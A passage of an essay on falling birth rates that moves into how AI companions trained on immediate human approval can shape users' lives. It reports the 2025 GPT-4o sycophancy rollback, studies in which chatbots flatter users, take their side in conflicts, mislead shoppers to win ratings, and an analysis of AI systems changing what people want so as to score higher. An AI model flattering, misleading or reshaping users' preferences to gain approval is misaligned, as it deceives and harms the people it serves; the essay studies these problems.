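In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin used the same form of argument against too many births. He imagined herdsmen sharing a pasture. Each gains the full value of an extra cow but bears only a small part of the damage from overgrazing, so they all add cows until the pasture fails. Hardin thought that parents in a welfare state were in a similar position, and he called for "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". By the formula above, 4.2 births per woman makes each generation twice as large as the last, so after five generations it is 32 times its original size. World fertility was about 5 when Hardin wrote. It has since fallen by more than half, in most countries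 without the coercion he thought necessary.

Some people still think a smaller population would be more sustainable. Nater (2025) argues in *The “real fertility crisis”?* that if people could avoid the births they don't want, the population would stabilise and put less pressure on the environment and public services. She writes for Population Connection, an American group that campaigns for slower population growth. She disagrees with people who fear depopulation about whether having fewer people would be worse, but both sides have reason to ask whether people are having the families they want.

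### Unmet wants

The fertility gap is the difference between the number of children people say they want and the number they have. UNFPA (2025), the United Nations' agency for reproductive health, attributes low birth rates mainly to this gap. Its director, Natalia Kanem, said the issue was "lack of choice, not desire". The agency and the polling company YouGov surveyed 14,000 adults in 14 countries. About one in five of those still of reproductive age expected not to have the number of children they wanted.

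That figure includes people who expected too many. Nater gives the full breakdown:

| Compared with their ideal number | Reproductive age (expected) | Aged 50 and over (actual) |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 37% | 38% |
| Fewer | 11% | 31% |
| More | 7% | 12% |
| Didn't know or wouldn't say | 45% | 19% |

UNFPA also reports that 40 percent of people over 50 did not have the number of children they wanted. This figure, too, seems to combine people who had too few with people who had too many, though those who had too few outnumber the others by more than two to one. Nearly half of the younger group gave no answer, so many people may not have settled on a number.

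Two was the most popular number in every country, including South Korea, where women have about 0.8 children on average. If we count "four or more" as four, the women who named a number wanted about 2.1 children on average, close to replacement. Nater points out that world fertility is already slightly above two, and concludes that unintended births are a bigger problem than wanted births that don't happen. That may be true of the total, but a world average can match what people want on average even when many of them have more or fewer children than they wanted. For example, a Nigerian woman might have a fourth child she didn't want, while a Korean woman never has the second child she hoped for.

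When the survey asked what had kept people, or might keep them, from having as many children as they wanted, 39 percent mentioned money, 21 percent unemployment or insecure work, and 19 percent housing. These answers are hard to interpret because "We can't afford another child" might come from a couple who would struggle to feed the child or from a couple who would have to give up their spare room and may prefer to keep it.

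Studies that compare early plans with later births avoid relying on memory. The demographers Eva Beaujouan and Caroline Berghammer used 1990s surveys that asked women in their early twenties how many children they intended to have, and compared the answers with how many children women born in the same years had by about 40. In the United States and all 19 European countries studied, women had fewer children on average than their generation had planned, and more of them were childless than had intended to be. The gap was usually largest among highly educated women. In an American study that followed the same people for years, S. Philip Morgan and Heather Rackin found that fewer than half of women had exactly the number they had intended at 24, while some had more and others had fewer.

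This is good evidence that plans and births differ, but not that every difference is an unmet want. A woman of 22 has usually never raised a child or spent ten years in a job she loves. She might plan three children and decide after two that her family is complete, or plan two and never find a partner. Only in the latter case does something stop her from having the children she planned, but Ruth would count towards the gap in either case.

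### Satisfied wants

In 1994, the economist Lant Pritchett argued that birth rates mostly follow what women want. Using surveys mainly from developing countries, he found that differences in desired family size accounted for about 90 percent of the differences in birth rates between countries. The supply of contraceptives explained very little of the rest. Pritchett got much the same result with other measures, including questions about future births. He tried these because mothers rarely tell an interviewer that one of their children was unwanted, so the family size they call ideal may rise with each birth.

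Pritchett's finding is strong evidence that wants matter, but it is compatible with a large fertility gap. If women in every country had exactly half a child fewer than they wanted, desired family size would still explain all the differences between countries. Pritchett was also comparing countries with very large families to countries with small ones, and the reasons people went from five children to two may not explain why they then went from two to one. In *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, an interview with Thompson, Fernández-Villaverde says he forecast in 2001 that fertility would drop a lot. For Colombia, where the rate was then about 3, he would probably have guessed 1.7 or 1.8 for 2026. He gives the actual figure as 1.1.

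Part of the recent fall is clearly what people want. Between 2007 and 2024, the American birth rate fell by 70 percent at ages 15–19 but by only 7 percent at ages 30–34, and it rose at ages 35–39. Unintended births also fell most sharply. A girl who avoids an accidental pregnancy at 17 has got what she wanted, although she may still want a child at 30.

The number of children people want has also fallen in some places. Thompson cites a 2026 study of Chinese survey data in which the share of young women with no desire for children rose from about 5 percent in 2012 to 47 percent in 2023. If those answers are sincere and lasting, widespread childlessness would be evidence that women are getting what they want. But young women's answers may change as they get older, and a change this large in 11 years raises the question of what caused it.

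Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) quotes what Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick call a conjecture, that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. They add that children come in whole numbers, so small changes in circumstances can have large effects. The US fertility rate fell from about 1.9 children per woman in 2000 to 1.57. This means roughly one woman in three had one child fewer, perhaps because something fairly minor changed a close decision.

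The number of children people want may also depend on how many children others have. In 2006, the demographers Wolfgang Lutz, Vegard Skirbekk and Maria Rita Testa proposed, as part of their "low-fertility trap" hypothesis, that people learn what a normal family looks like from the families around them. If each generation wanted as many children as the previous generation had, but had 0.3 fewer on average because of the usual obstacles, both the number wanted and the number born would fall by 0.3 per generation.

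| Generation | Average wanted | Average had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

The fertility gap never grows, so a survey in any generation would show that people have nearly as many children as they want. But the third generation wants fewer children partly because the first had fewer than it wanted, much like an adaptive preference that has spread through a whole society.

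Low birth rates may reduce the number of children people want in some countries, but they don't always do so. A 2001 survey found that young people in Germany and Austria, where birth rates had been low for decades, wanted only about 1.7 children. China, where most city families were allowed only one child for 35 years, also fits this pattern. But Sobotka and Beaujouan found that the two-child ideal persisted in nearly all of Europe. In South Korea, two was still the most popular number in UNFPA's survey after 20 years of extremely low birth rates. Germany's birth rate rose to about 1.6 children per woman by 2016, though it has since fallen again.

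### A trap that nobody would choose together

Having children may be better when more people have them. Parents whose friends are also parents can share childcare and advice, and their children have someone to play with. Suppose family life is worth 10*s* − 4 to a person, where *s* is the share of her friends with children, and a childless life is worth 2 whatever her friends do. If 80 percent of her friends have children, family life is worth 4 and she chooses it, but if only 20 percent do, it's worth −2 and she doesn't. Members of a group of friends are better off if they all have children (6 each) than if none do (2 each), but nobody in a childless group can improve her life by being the only one to have a child.

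Economists call this a collective trap. If Ruth were in one, she could truthfully say that she didn't want children as things were, and her choices would match her words. An AI could study both for years without discovering that she would have preferred a different situation.

To detect a trap, researchers have to ask people what they want the whole group to do. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and three other economists offered American college students money to deactivate their TikTok accounts for four weeks. When everyone else would stay on the app, students wanted about 59 dollars on average to leave, as one would expect if they valued it. But when the offer also covered the other students at their university, they were willing to pay about 28 dollars on average for everyone, including themselves, to leave. Fear of missing out was part of the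 reason they stayed.

Nobody appears to have measured a trap in decisions about having children in this way. An equivalent experiment would be very hard to run, because researchers can't temporarily change how many children everyone in a town has. The closest evidence is probably a model of South Korea by the economists Seongeun Kim, Michèle Tertilt and Minchul Yum. Korean parents spend heavily on private tutoring, partly so that their children don't fall behind other people's, and this makes each child more expensive. In the model, Korean fertility would be 28 percent higher if parents did not care how their children compared with others. This is a plausible trap, because every family might welcome an agreement to spend less on tutoring, but no family can bring one about alone. However, the 28 percent depends on the model's assumptions, and the study did not offer parents such an agreement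 to see whether they would accept it.

There is also direct evidence that people's choices about having children depend on each other, which is necessary for a trap. Nicoletta Balbo and Nicola Barban found that young Americans were more likely to have a first child in the couple of years after a friend had one. This doesn't show that people would prefer everyone to have more children.

### Did smartphones lower the birth rate?

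Two studies from 2026 attribute some of the fall to smartphones. From June 2007 to February 2011, Americans could use an iPhone only on AT&T's network. *Is the iPhone Birth Control?* (Myers and Hooper, 2026) therefore compared 914 counties where AT&T's mobile broadband reached more than 90 percent of people with 1,399 counties where it reached less than 10 percent. Teenage births fell by 26 percent in the first group and about 14 percent in the second.

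That comparison alone proves little, since counties with good coverage were richer and much more urban. Myers and Hooper therefore gave more weight to the low-coverage counties that most resembled those with good coverage. They matched counties first on characteristics such as race, voting and urban population, and then, in a separate analysis, on how their birth rates had been changing before the iPhone. They estimated that access to the iPhone cut births by 4.5 to 8 percent at ages 15–19 and by 3.2 to 6.6 percent at 20–24, with smaller effects at most older ages. This would account for 33 to 52 percent of the fall in the overall American birth rate between 2007 and 2011.

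They also checked counties with good coverage from Verizon or Sprint, which could not yet sell the iPhone. Births to young women there did not fall unusually in 2008 and 2009, so some other trait of counties with fast mobile networks doesn't seem to explain the result. Teenage births did fall there in 2011, after those companies had begun selling Android smartphones. This is the study's best evidence. But it found no effect among Black women, which is hard to explain if smartphones changed young people's social lives in general.

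The demographer Jennifer Dowd is not convinced. *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?* points out that AT&T built its network where customers had money, and that the worst recession in decades began six months after the iPhone went on sale. If the recession hit cities harder, its effect on births could look like an effect of the phone. The first method also relied so heavily on a few similar counties that its comparison group was equivalent to only about 77 counties. Only about one in eight Americans aged 20–24 had an iPhone in 2011, so by Myers and Hooper's rough calculation, the phone would have had to reduce births by 14 to 37 percent among couples in which at least one partner owned one to account for their result. Dowd suggests checking whether AT&T's coverage also predicts home foreclosures. If it does, the study has probably picked up some of the recession's effect.

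*The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) examines teenage births in 128 countries. In 19 rich countries, the typical teenage birth rate was almost flat in 2007 and was soon falling by more than 6 percent a year. The same change happened in Australia, even though it had no recession. To test whether better networks caused the fall in the United States, the researchers used the ruggedness of each county's land, because broadband and mobile networks are harder to build in the mountains. Counties that had better networks because they were flatter had larger falls in teenage births. The method works only if ruggedness doesn't affect births in other ways. That is debatable because mountain counties also differ in jobs and religion, although the researchers adjusted for religion and voting.

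They found no response among women over 25 once they subtracted each country's overall trend in births. But women over 25 have most of the babies, so their births largely determine that trend, and subtracting it would hide much of any effect on them. Myers and Hooper did find reductions at older ages. *Wide and Shallow*, a second paper by Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026), extends the idea to adults with a model in which digital contact gives people many weak ties but fewer of the deep ones that lead to partnership and children.

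Their first paper explains the fall in teenage births as a tipping point. Let *m* be the share of a teenager's friends who socialise by phone, and *p* the price of a phone adjusted for its quality. With the numbers the paper uses in a diagram, meeting in person is worth 1 − *m* to a teenager with no special taste for it, and the phone is worth 1.5 + 2*m* − *p*. At a price of 2, she does whatever her friends do. If the price falls below 0.5, she prefers the phone even when all her friends are out together, so the group moves online. They all stay online even if the price then rises back to 2. Taking away one teenager's phone doesn't help her, because her friends are still online.

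However, tipping isn't necessarily a trap. With these numbers, she gets more than 3 when everyone is online at a price below 0.5, but only 1 when everyone meets in person. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo also link mobile coverage to more teenage suicides, which suggests that the real payoffs from being online are lower. To show that it is a trap, someone would still have to ask teenagers how much they would pay for everyone to log off, as Bursztyn and the other economists did.

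If smartphones did lower birth rates, the national surveys that Myers and Hooper use give mixed evidence on whether people got more of what they wanted. Between 2002 and the late 2010s, the share of girls aged 15–19 who had had sex in the past month hardly changed, while contraceptive use at last sex rose from 84 to 94 percent. Phones may have helped these girls mainly by giving them information. Among women aged 25–29, the share who had had sex in the past month fell from 75 to 61 percent. Some of those women may be glad of the time to themselves, but others may be lonely and have fewer chances to meet a partner, and birth statistics don't show which women are in which group.

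### China's rules on AI companions

AI companions can hold a conversation, so they could replace more of a person's social life than an early iPhone did, although nobody has yet shown that they reduce births. Chinese rules that took effect on July 15, 2026 treat emotional dependence on AI as a risk in itself. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) explains that the rules cover services that imitate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Ordinary customer service and work assistants are exempt.

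Companies may not design a companion to make users dependent or to replace their real relationships, and may not manipulate users into decisions against their own interests. The system must suggest a break after two hours of continuous use and prominently warn users if it detects overdependence. It may not act as a virtual partner or relative for anyone under 18. A company must file a safety assessment before launching a service, and again when it reaches a million registered users.

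China's two most popular AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, responded by shutting down the personas that users had created, with about ten days' notice. Some users lost companions modelled on dead relatives, and others lost companions they had thought of as lovers. Some smaller apps kept running. The rule targets companies rather than users, as Mill would have preferred, but for the people who lost companions the result was much the same as a ban.

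The official aims are to protect users, especially minors, from dependence and manipulation. Some journalists and analysts suspect that the government also wants young people to find human partners and have children. This is plausible. People aged 18 to 24 will make up about 65 percent of the market, according to a forecast in the Chinese press, and a government worried about marriage might well forbid companions to replace real relationships. But the requirements that Just Security describes contain nothing about births, and they give special protection to children and old people, whose use of companions has little effect on the birth rate. American states have also begun to regulate companions, mostly to prevent suicide and protect children. The rules make sense without a demographic motive, so they aren't good evidence of one.

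Under these rules, Ruth's companion would tell her to take a break after two hours, but it would not have to mention that she once wanted children.

### When governments overrode what people wanted

During the 1970s, a Chinese campaign for later marriage and fewer births helped reduce fertility from nearly 6 births per woman to under 3. The one-child policy began only after that fall, around 1980. In 1983 alone, doctors sterilised about 20 million people, many of them against their will. Some parents who wanted a son aborted girls, and by the mid-2000s about 120 boys were born for every 100 girls. Demographers still disagree about how many births the policy prevented, since fertility also fell quickly in neighbouring countries without such a rule.

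The government allowed every couple two children from 2016 and three from 2021, but births fell from about 18 million in 2016 to 9.5 million in 2024. Perhaps few couples still wanted more children, and the earlier limit had long made little difference. Or perhaps a generation raised without siblings had come to see one child as normal, as the low-fertility trap hypothesis predicts.

India's government suspended civil liberties from 1975 to 1977 and used the opportunity to run a mass sterilisation campaign. Officials had quotas to fill, and some teachers lost pay if they did not bring in enough people. Doctors sterilised about 8 million people in one year, mostly men, and some of the men died. Voters removed the government in 1977, and many Indians distrusted family planning for years afterwards. India's fertility rate has since fallen to about 2 children per woman without a similar campaign.

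Romania, by contrast, tried to raise its birth rate by banning abortion in 1966. Fertility rose from 1.9 to 3.7 children per woman in one year. But people found ways around the ban, and by the early 1980s the rate was back to about 2. Around 10,000 women died after illegal abortions. When a new government lifted the ban at the end of 1989, deaths of women in pregnancy and childbirth fell by about half within a year.

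In Romania, force changed the number of births faster than it changed what people wanted, and the effect faded as people learned to evade the rules. These cases show that governments confident about the right birth rate can do terrible harm, whether they are trying to raise it or lower it, and can keep doing it after the original reason has gone. China was still fining parents for extra children when its fertility had been below replacement for 20 years. The cases don't prove that coercion never changes a birth rate for long.

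In 1994, 179 governments met in Cairo and agreed that couples and individuals have the right to decide "freely and responsibly" how many children to have, and that governments should not impose targets on family-planning services. They expected education, health care and contraception to bring birth rates down through people's own choices. Most delegates were worried about high birth rates, but the principle applies just as well to low ones.

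Part of the difficulty is in what "responsibly" means. Under the programme, parents should consider the needs of their children and their responsibilities to the community, but the judgement is left to them. This is a sound rule for governments, which can use police to force people to comply, but it gives less guidance about an AI that can influence Ruth without forcing her.

### Telling the explanations apart

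Researchers could distinguish unmet wants, satisfied wants and a collective trap better by asking each person three questions than by asking the usual one about ideal family size. The three questions are how many children she expects to have, how many she would have if money, housing and finding a partner were no obstacle, and how many she would have if her friends had the same number.

| As things are | Without the obstacles | If friends did the same | Likely explanation |
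|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | Unmet wants |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Satisfied wants |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | A collective trap |

People don't have to act on their answers to hypothetical questions, so researchers would also have to see what people do when circumstances change. If birth rates are low because people can't have the children they want, removing an obstacle should raise them. Brazil has lotteries for housing credit, and a study of the winners found that getting a home raised the number of children by about a third among people aged 20 to 25, but by only about 3 percent on average. Cash seems to have less effect. Myers and Hooper cite a review by Lyman Stone, who found that extra child benefits worth 10 percent of a household's income raise birth rates by between 0.5 and 4.1 percent. Even the higher figure would take the United States only from 1.57 to about 1.63 children per woman. This is evidence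 against the idea that most people who want more children lack only the money, but they may face other obstacles that a child benefit doesn't remove, such as not having a partner.

If birth rates were falling because people wanted fewer children, the number of children they said they wanted would fall before births did, and most people who stayed childless would not regret it when asked years later. To check whether people wanted fewer children only because births had already fallen, researchers could compare people from similar families, some of whom grew up around large families and others around small ones.

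The best test for a trap would be an offer to a whole group. For instance, a city could let parents vote on a binding limit on private tutoring, and see whether they supported it and then had more children. China banned most for-profit tutoring in school subjects in 2021 and births kept falling, but much of the tutoring moved underground and nobody had asked the parents. The sudden closure of Doubao's and Qwen's personas could also be informative. If former users started dating more than similar people whose apps stayed open, the personas had probably been taking the place of partners. Researchers would also need to ask the former users whether they were glad of the change.

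Ruth's companion could ask her the three survey questions when she is 33. If she answered one, two and two, it could help her look for a bigger flat or a partner. If she answered one to all three, it could drop the subject. If she answered one, one and two, a companion that served only her could do little, because the obstacle would be what her friends were doing. The company that made it might also talk to her friends every evening and could encourage all of them at once, but none of them would have asked it to.

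## What happens when AI systems are trained on immediate approval

An AI companion could keep Ruth at home without anyone at the company intending it. Companies shape how a chatbot talks partly by training it on the answers people like. If people like hearing that a quiet evening is a good idea, the chatbot will learn to tell them so.

### How RLHF works

The best-known method is RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its standard form it has four steps:

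1. A language model writes two answers, a and b, to the same request.
2. A person, called a rater, picks the one they like better.
3. From many thousands of these choices, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a score, r.
4. The developer trains the language model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before.

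In the third step, the developer adjusts the scores until they predict the raters' choices as well as possible, using the formula

P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

P(a over b) is the chance that a rater picks a over b. It is 50 percent if the two options have equal scores, 73 percent if a scores 1 point higher, and 95 percent if a scores 3 points higher. This is the two-option case of the model of choice that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise.

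Suppose Ruth tells her companion that a friend has invited her to a party but she feels tired. One possible answer says she deserves a night in. Another reminds her that she wanted to meet people and suggests going for an hour. If 70 percent of raters prefer the first answer, its score will be about 0.85 higher. In theory, the fourth step produces a model that gives each answer with a probability proportional to

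(original probability) × exp(r/λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. If the model used to give both answers equally often and λ is 0.2, it will now give the first one (0.7/0.3)⁵ ≈ 69 times as often as the second. A preference shared by 70 percent of raters has become what the model says about 99 percent of the time, even to people who would have liked a push.

The raters chose before anybody could know whether Ruth would have enjoyed the party or met someone there. The formula would work just as well if raters chose a year later, but a company would have to wait a year for its data. The delay would add little for many tasks, such as writing code, where a person can see at once whether the code runs, but it would matter much more when people ask for advice about their lives.

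Companies now train models on written principles and on examples that other models generate, as well as on human feedback, which is still central.

### An update that flattered people

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update because the new version flattered people and praised their bad ideas. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

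The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up ratings mattered. The trial results are more informative, because they came from people who were using the flattering model and had no complaint about it.

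### Does flattery do any harm?

Researchers call a model's excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured it in 11 models, using 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51 percent of the time on average.

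The researchers then ran two randomised experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read either a flattering answer or one that agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who had talked to a flattering chatbot rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Both effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, at about 2 and 1.5 points.

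In both experiments, people rated the flattering answers about 9 percent higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would make it more flattering.

This is good evidence that flattery changes how people see a conflict, because Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to the flattering chatbot. It is weaker evidence of lasting harm, because they asked people what they intended to do, not what they later did. In the second experiment, nobody heard the other person's side, so some of the people who felt more in the right may have been right.

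### Conversations that people rate highly

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Anthropic's Claude, all from one week in December 2025, for ones that might disempower users. They defined disempowerment as leading users to false beliefs, value judgments that were not really their own, or actions that went against their values. For example, some users asked Claude for complete messages to send to people they were attracted to, and seem to have sent them word for word. A few came back regretting it and wrote that "it wasn't me".

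Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. But at that rate, a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

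The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs (often expressions of regret) of having acted or judged against their own values. But ratings were above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. People marked Claude down for harm they had noticed, and people who have adopted a false belief usually don't notice.

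These ratings come from users who chose to give them, and Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same users would have rated a different answer. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why, but people may have become more comfortable telling Claude about their problems.

They also tested whether a reward model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful, honest and harmless would give disempowering answers higher scores. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such answers and collected 32 answers to each. On these prompts, choosing the answers with the highest scores barely raised or lowered the share that were disempowering. This null result matters because raters' approval is supposed to cause harm through the reward model.

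### Following people for longer

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on a four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

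At first the chatbot's voices seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent on it than text did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier than those who had open-ended ones, but less dependent. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent, and they socialised less. However, participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may simply have used it more.

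The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, ran a randomised trial in which about 2,300 people in Britain talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes. About three-quarters of those who discussed their health, career or relationships later reported following its advice. After two or three weeks, their wellbeing was no better than that of people who had only chatted casually with it. The advice may have been poor, or 20 minutes of even good advice may be too little to change how somebody's life is going. People do not follow every suggestion, though. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites an experiment in which people were much less likely to adopt moral advice if the chatbot justified it badly.

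Some results are positive. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which AI companions reduced loneliness and practising a difficult conversation with an AI made people more confident in the real one. People who already have a moderate number of friends seem to benefit most. The review also describes a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive when they began using AI but slowly lost expertise.

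These trials can't show whether Ruth's companion left her better or worse off, because the longest lasted four weeks and she used it for fifteen years.

### When the AI changes what people want

Another difficulty with a fifteen-year trial is that the companion might change what participants want before researchers ask them how things went. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and four colleagues at Berkeley, illustrates this with a man called Bob.

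Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If an AI shows him some, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. Suppose that being shown them is worth −100 to Bob as he is now and +100 to the Bob he would become, and that being left alone is worth 0. An AI that maximises his satisfaction as he feels it at each step, over n steps, compares 0 with

−100 + 100(n − 1)

This is positive whenever n is more than 2, so the AI will convert him, and afterwards he will approve.

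Bob's approval can't show that the AI was right to convert him, because the AI produced it. If approval afterwards were enough, a sufficiently persuasive system could justify any change it made. But it would also be a mistake always to side with what the person wanted before the change. If the AI had talked a heavy drinker into giving up alcohol, most people would side with the drinker's later view. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics doesn't distinguish this case from Bob's, so somebody has to judge which changes are acceptable.

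They examine eight objectives that a designer might choose, and find a flaw in each.

| What the AI tries to satisfy | Flaw |
|---|---|
| The person's wants at each moment | Changing her wants to ones that are easier to satisfy raises the score |
| Her wants at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so changing her pays even better |
| Her wants at the start | The AI may hold her to wants she would have outgrown, or make her later self miserable |
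| The wants she would have had without the AI | The AI can't help her develop better ones, and may still influence her in unwelcome ways |
| Her wants at each moment, as long as they develop as they would have without the AI | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Her wants right now, ignoring the future | One step can be enough to do harm, as with clickbait, and the AI is less capable |
| A single set of wants that somebody has judged to be correct | Somebody has to make that judgment, and pursuing those wants may still change her |
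| Every set of wants she could come to have, so that none of them ranks the AI below having no AI | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Feeds that maximise clicks resemble the first objective. RLHF resembles the second, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. It can also resemble the sixth, because the ratings usually don't reflect what happens afterwards. Coherent extrapolated volition is an example of the seventh.

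Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit to explain the flaw in the third objective. Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Similarly, an AI that served only the wants Ruth had at 30 might still urge her to have children after she had good reasons not to.

Rewarding an AI for longer-term results solves only part of the problem. It helps with clickbait, which gets a click today but loses the reader's trust later. But an AI has more opportunity to change somebody over a year than in an evening, and more time to be rewarded for the change.

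### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that any AI people use a lot will affect what they want. They think designers should aim at people's wellbeing but limit how the system may change them along the way. They propose five limits:

- The system should not set a person's short-term wants against her deeper commitments.
- She should be able to look back on what happened and approve of it.
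- The system should not change her preferences too much or too quickly.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

To apply the third limit, a designer has to compare Ruth with how she would have been without the companion. Suppose that her wish for children, on a ten-point scale, would have fallen from 8 to 5 without the companion and falls to 2 with it. The companion caused three of the six points of decline. But "without the companion" could mean Ruth alone, Ruth with a different app or Ruth with a good friend, and each comparison may give a different number. Kanwal and Tran say the right comparison depends on the setting. An AI tutor, for example, might be compared with a human tutor.

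Their fourth limit would protect Bob if the conspiracy theories were false. Ruth is harder to protect because her companion told her nothing false, and at 45 she approves. The first limit might even work against her plan, because her evenings stop conflicting with her wish for children once that wish is gone. Kanwal and Tran add up conflict over time, so the total would be lower if the wish faded quickly.

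The last limit helps her most, because it gives an unsure companion another reason to raise the subject of children when she is 33. Kanwal and Tran have not tested the framework, and they leave open how strict each limit should be.

### Asking people after they know the result

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose a more direct change to RLHF. They would let raters see the consequences of each answer before choosing between them. In ordinary RLHF, raters have to guess those consequences, and the answer itself can influence their guess. For example, if a shopping chatbot overstates how sharp a television's screen is, a customer who is happy with the purchase but hasn't yet used the television will rate the chatbot highly.

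Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. After a customer decides what to buy, a language model determines whether the product meets her needs. The rater judges the conversation only after that. The simulation doesn't use the chatbot's sales talk, so exaggerating no longer improves its ratings. During training, the customers and raters were also language models.

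The researchers then tested the resulting chatbots on 200 people. Each person had a requirement, such as a very high screen resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. They rated the chatbot right after deciding whether to buy, and again after learning whether they had got what they needed. True utility was 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if the product didn't meet the requirement. If it did, true utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid, so someone who paid £1,000 when the cheapest suitable product was £800 scored 0.8.

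| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would not have known that one chatbot was misleading its customers. This remedy is the best tested, and in simulations it also worked for restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses. The shopping chatbot also became more truthful on general tests.

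But shopping is an easy case, because the researchers told each participant what she needed and she found out within minutes whether she had got it. Their mathematics also assumes that a person's preferences don't change. If a model simulated Ruth at 45, it might correctly predict that she would be content, and a rater would then approve of the companion. Hindsight corrects false expectations, but it doesn't show whether the person has adapted to what she got.

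### Measuring how things turn out

Denton and colleagues, like Laukkonen and colleagues, want developers to use evidence collected over months and years. They warn against repeating what happened with recommender systems. When platforms realised that clicks were a poor measure of what people valued, many began to optimise for long-term value. But they usually measured it by whether users kept coming back, so a companion that Ruth never managed to leave would count as a complete success.

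Diaries and repeated surveys would be better measures, but they are hard to run on a large scale. It is also difficult to tell whether a change in someone's life came from the chatbot or from something else, such as a new job. The results usually arrive after a company has finished building the model, too late to affect its training. Denton and colleagues describe these obstacles and call for new methods but don't test any.

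In *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that companies keep their ordinary chatbots and add at least one mode that people could choose for help with their long-term wellbeing. In this mode, a user could ask the model to be a concierge that does what she says, a collaborator that thinks with her, or a coach that challenges her.

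Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a person they like is losing interest. One comforting answer may be fine, but after weeks of them the user may have put off facing the truth, and no rating of a single answer would reveal this. They suggest three ways of training for the longer term. The cheapest is to reward answers for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as encouraging someone to see another person's point of view. A more expensive one is to train a model to predict from the start of a conversation how it will turn out. The most expensive is to ask people weeks later what they regret, and to compare whole conversations on that basis.

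They take the danger of paternalism seriously. The model would have to explain briefly why it disagreed, citing the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could always overrule it or leave the mode. They admit that defaults and labels would still steer people. They also argue that redesigning the app without changing the training would not be enough, because a coach built on a model trained for approval would keep slipping back into agreement. That seems likely, though they offer no experiment to show it.

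Letting people choose the mode is good protection for those who don't want a coach, but it also limits how many people a coach can help. Only 28 percent of customers accepted the Philippine bank's locked savings account. Ruth might well have chosen a coach at 30, when she had a plan, but by 40 she would probably have seen no need for a coach.

### What the developers' own rules say

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec both have rules against flattery. The constitution, which dates from January 2026, warns that technology can easily serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friendship is good for them and not because they feel compelled to. It also says that if someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude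 should generally lean towards respecting their choice.

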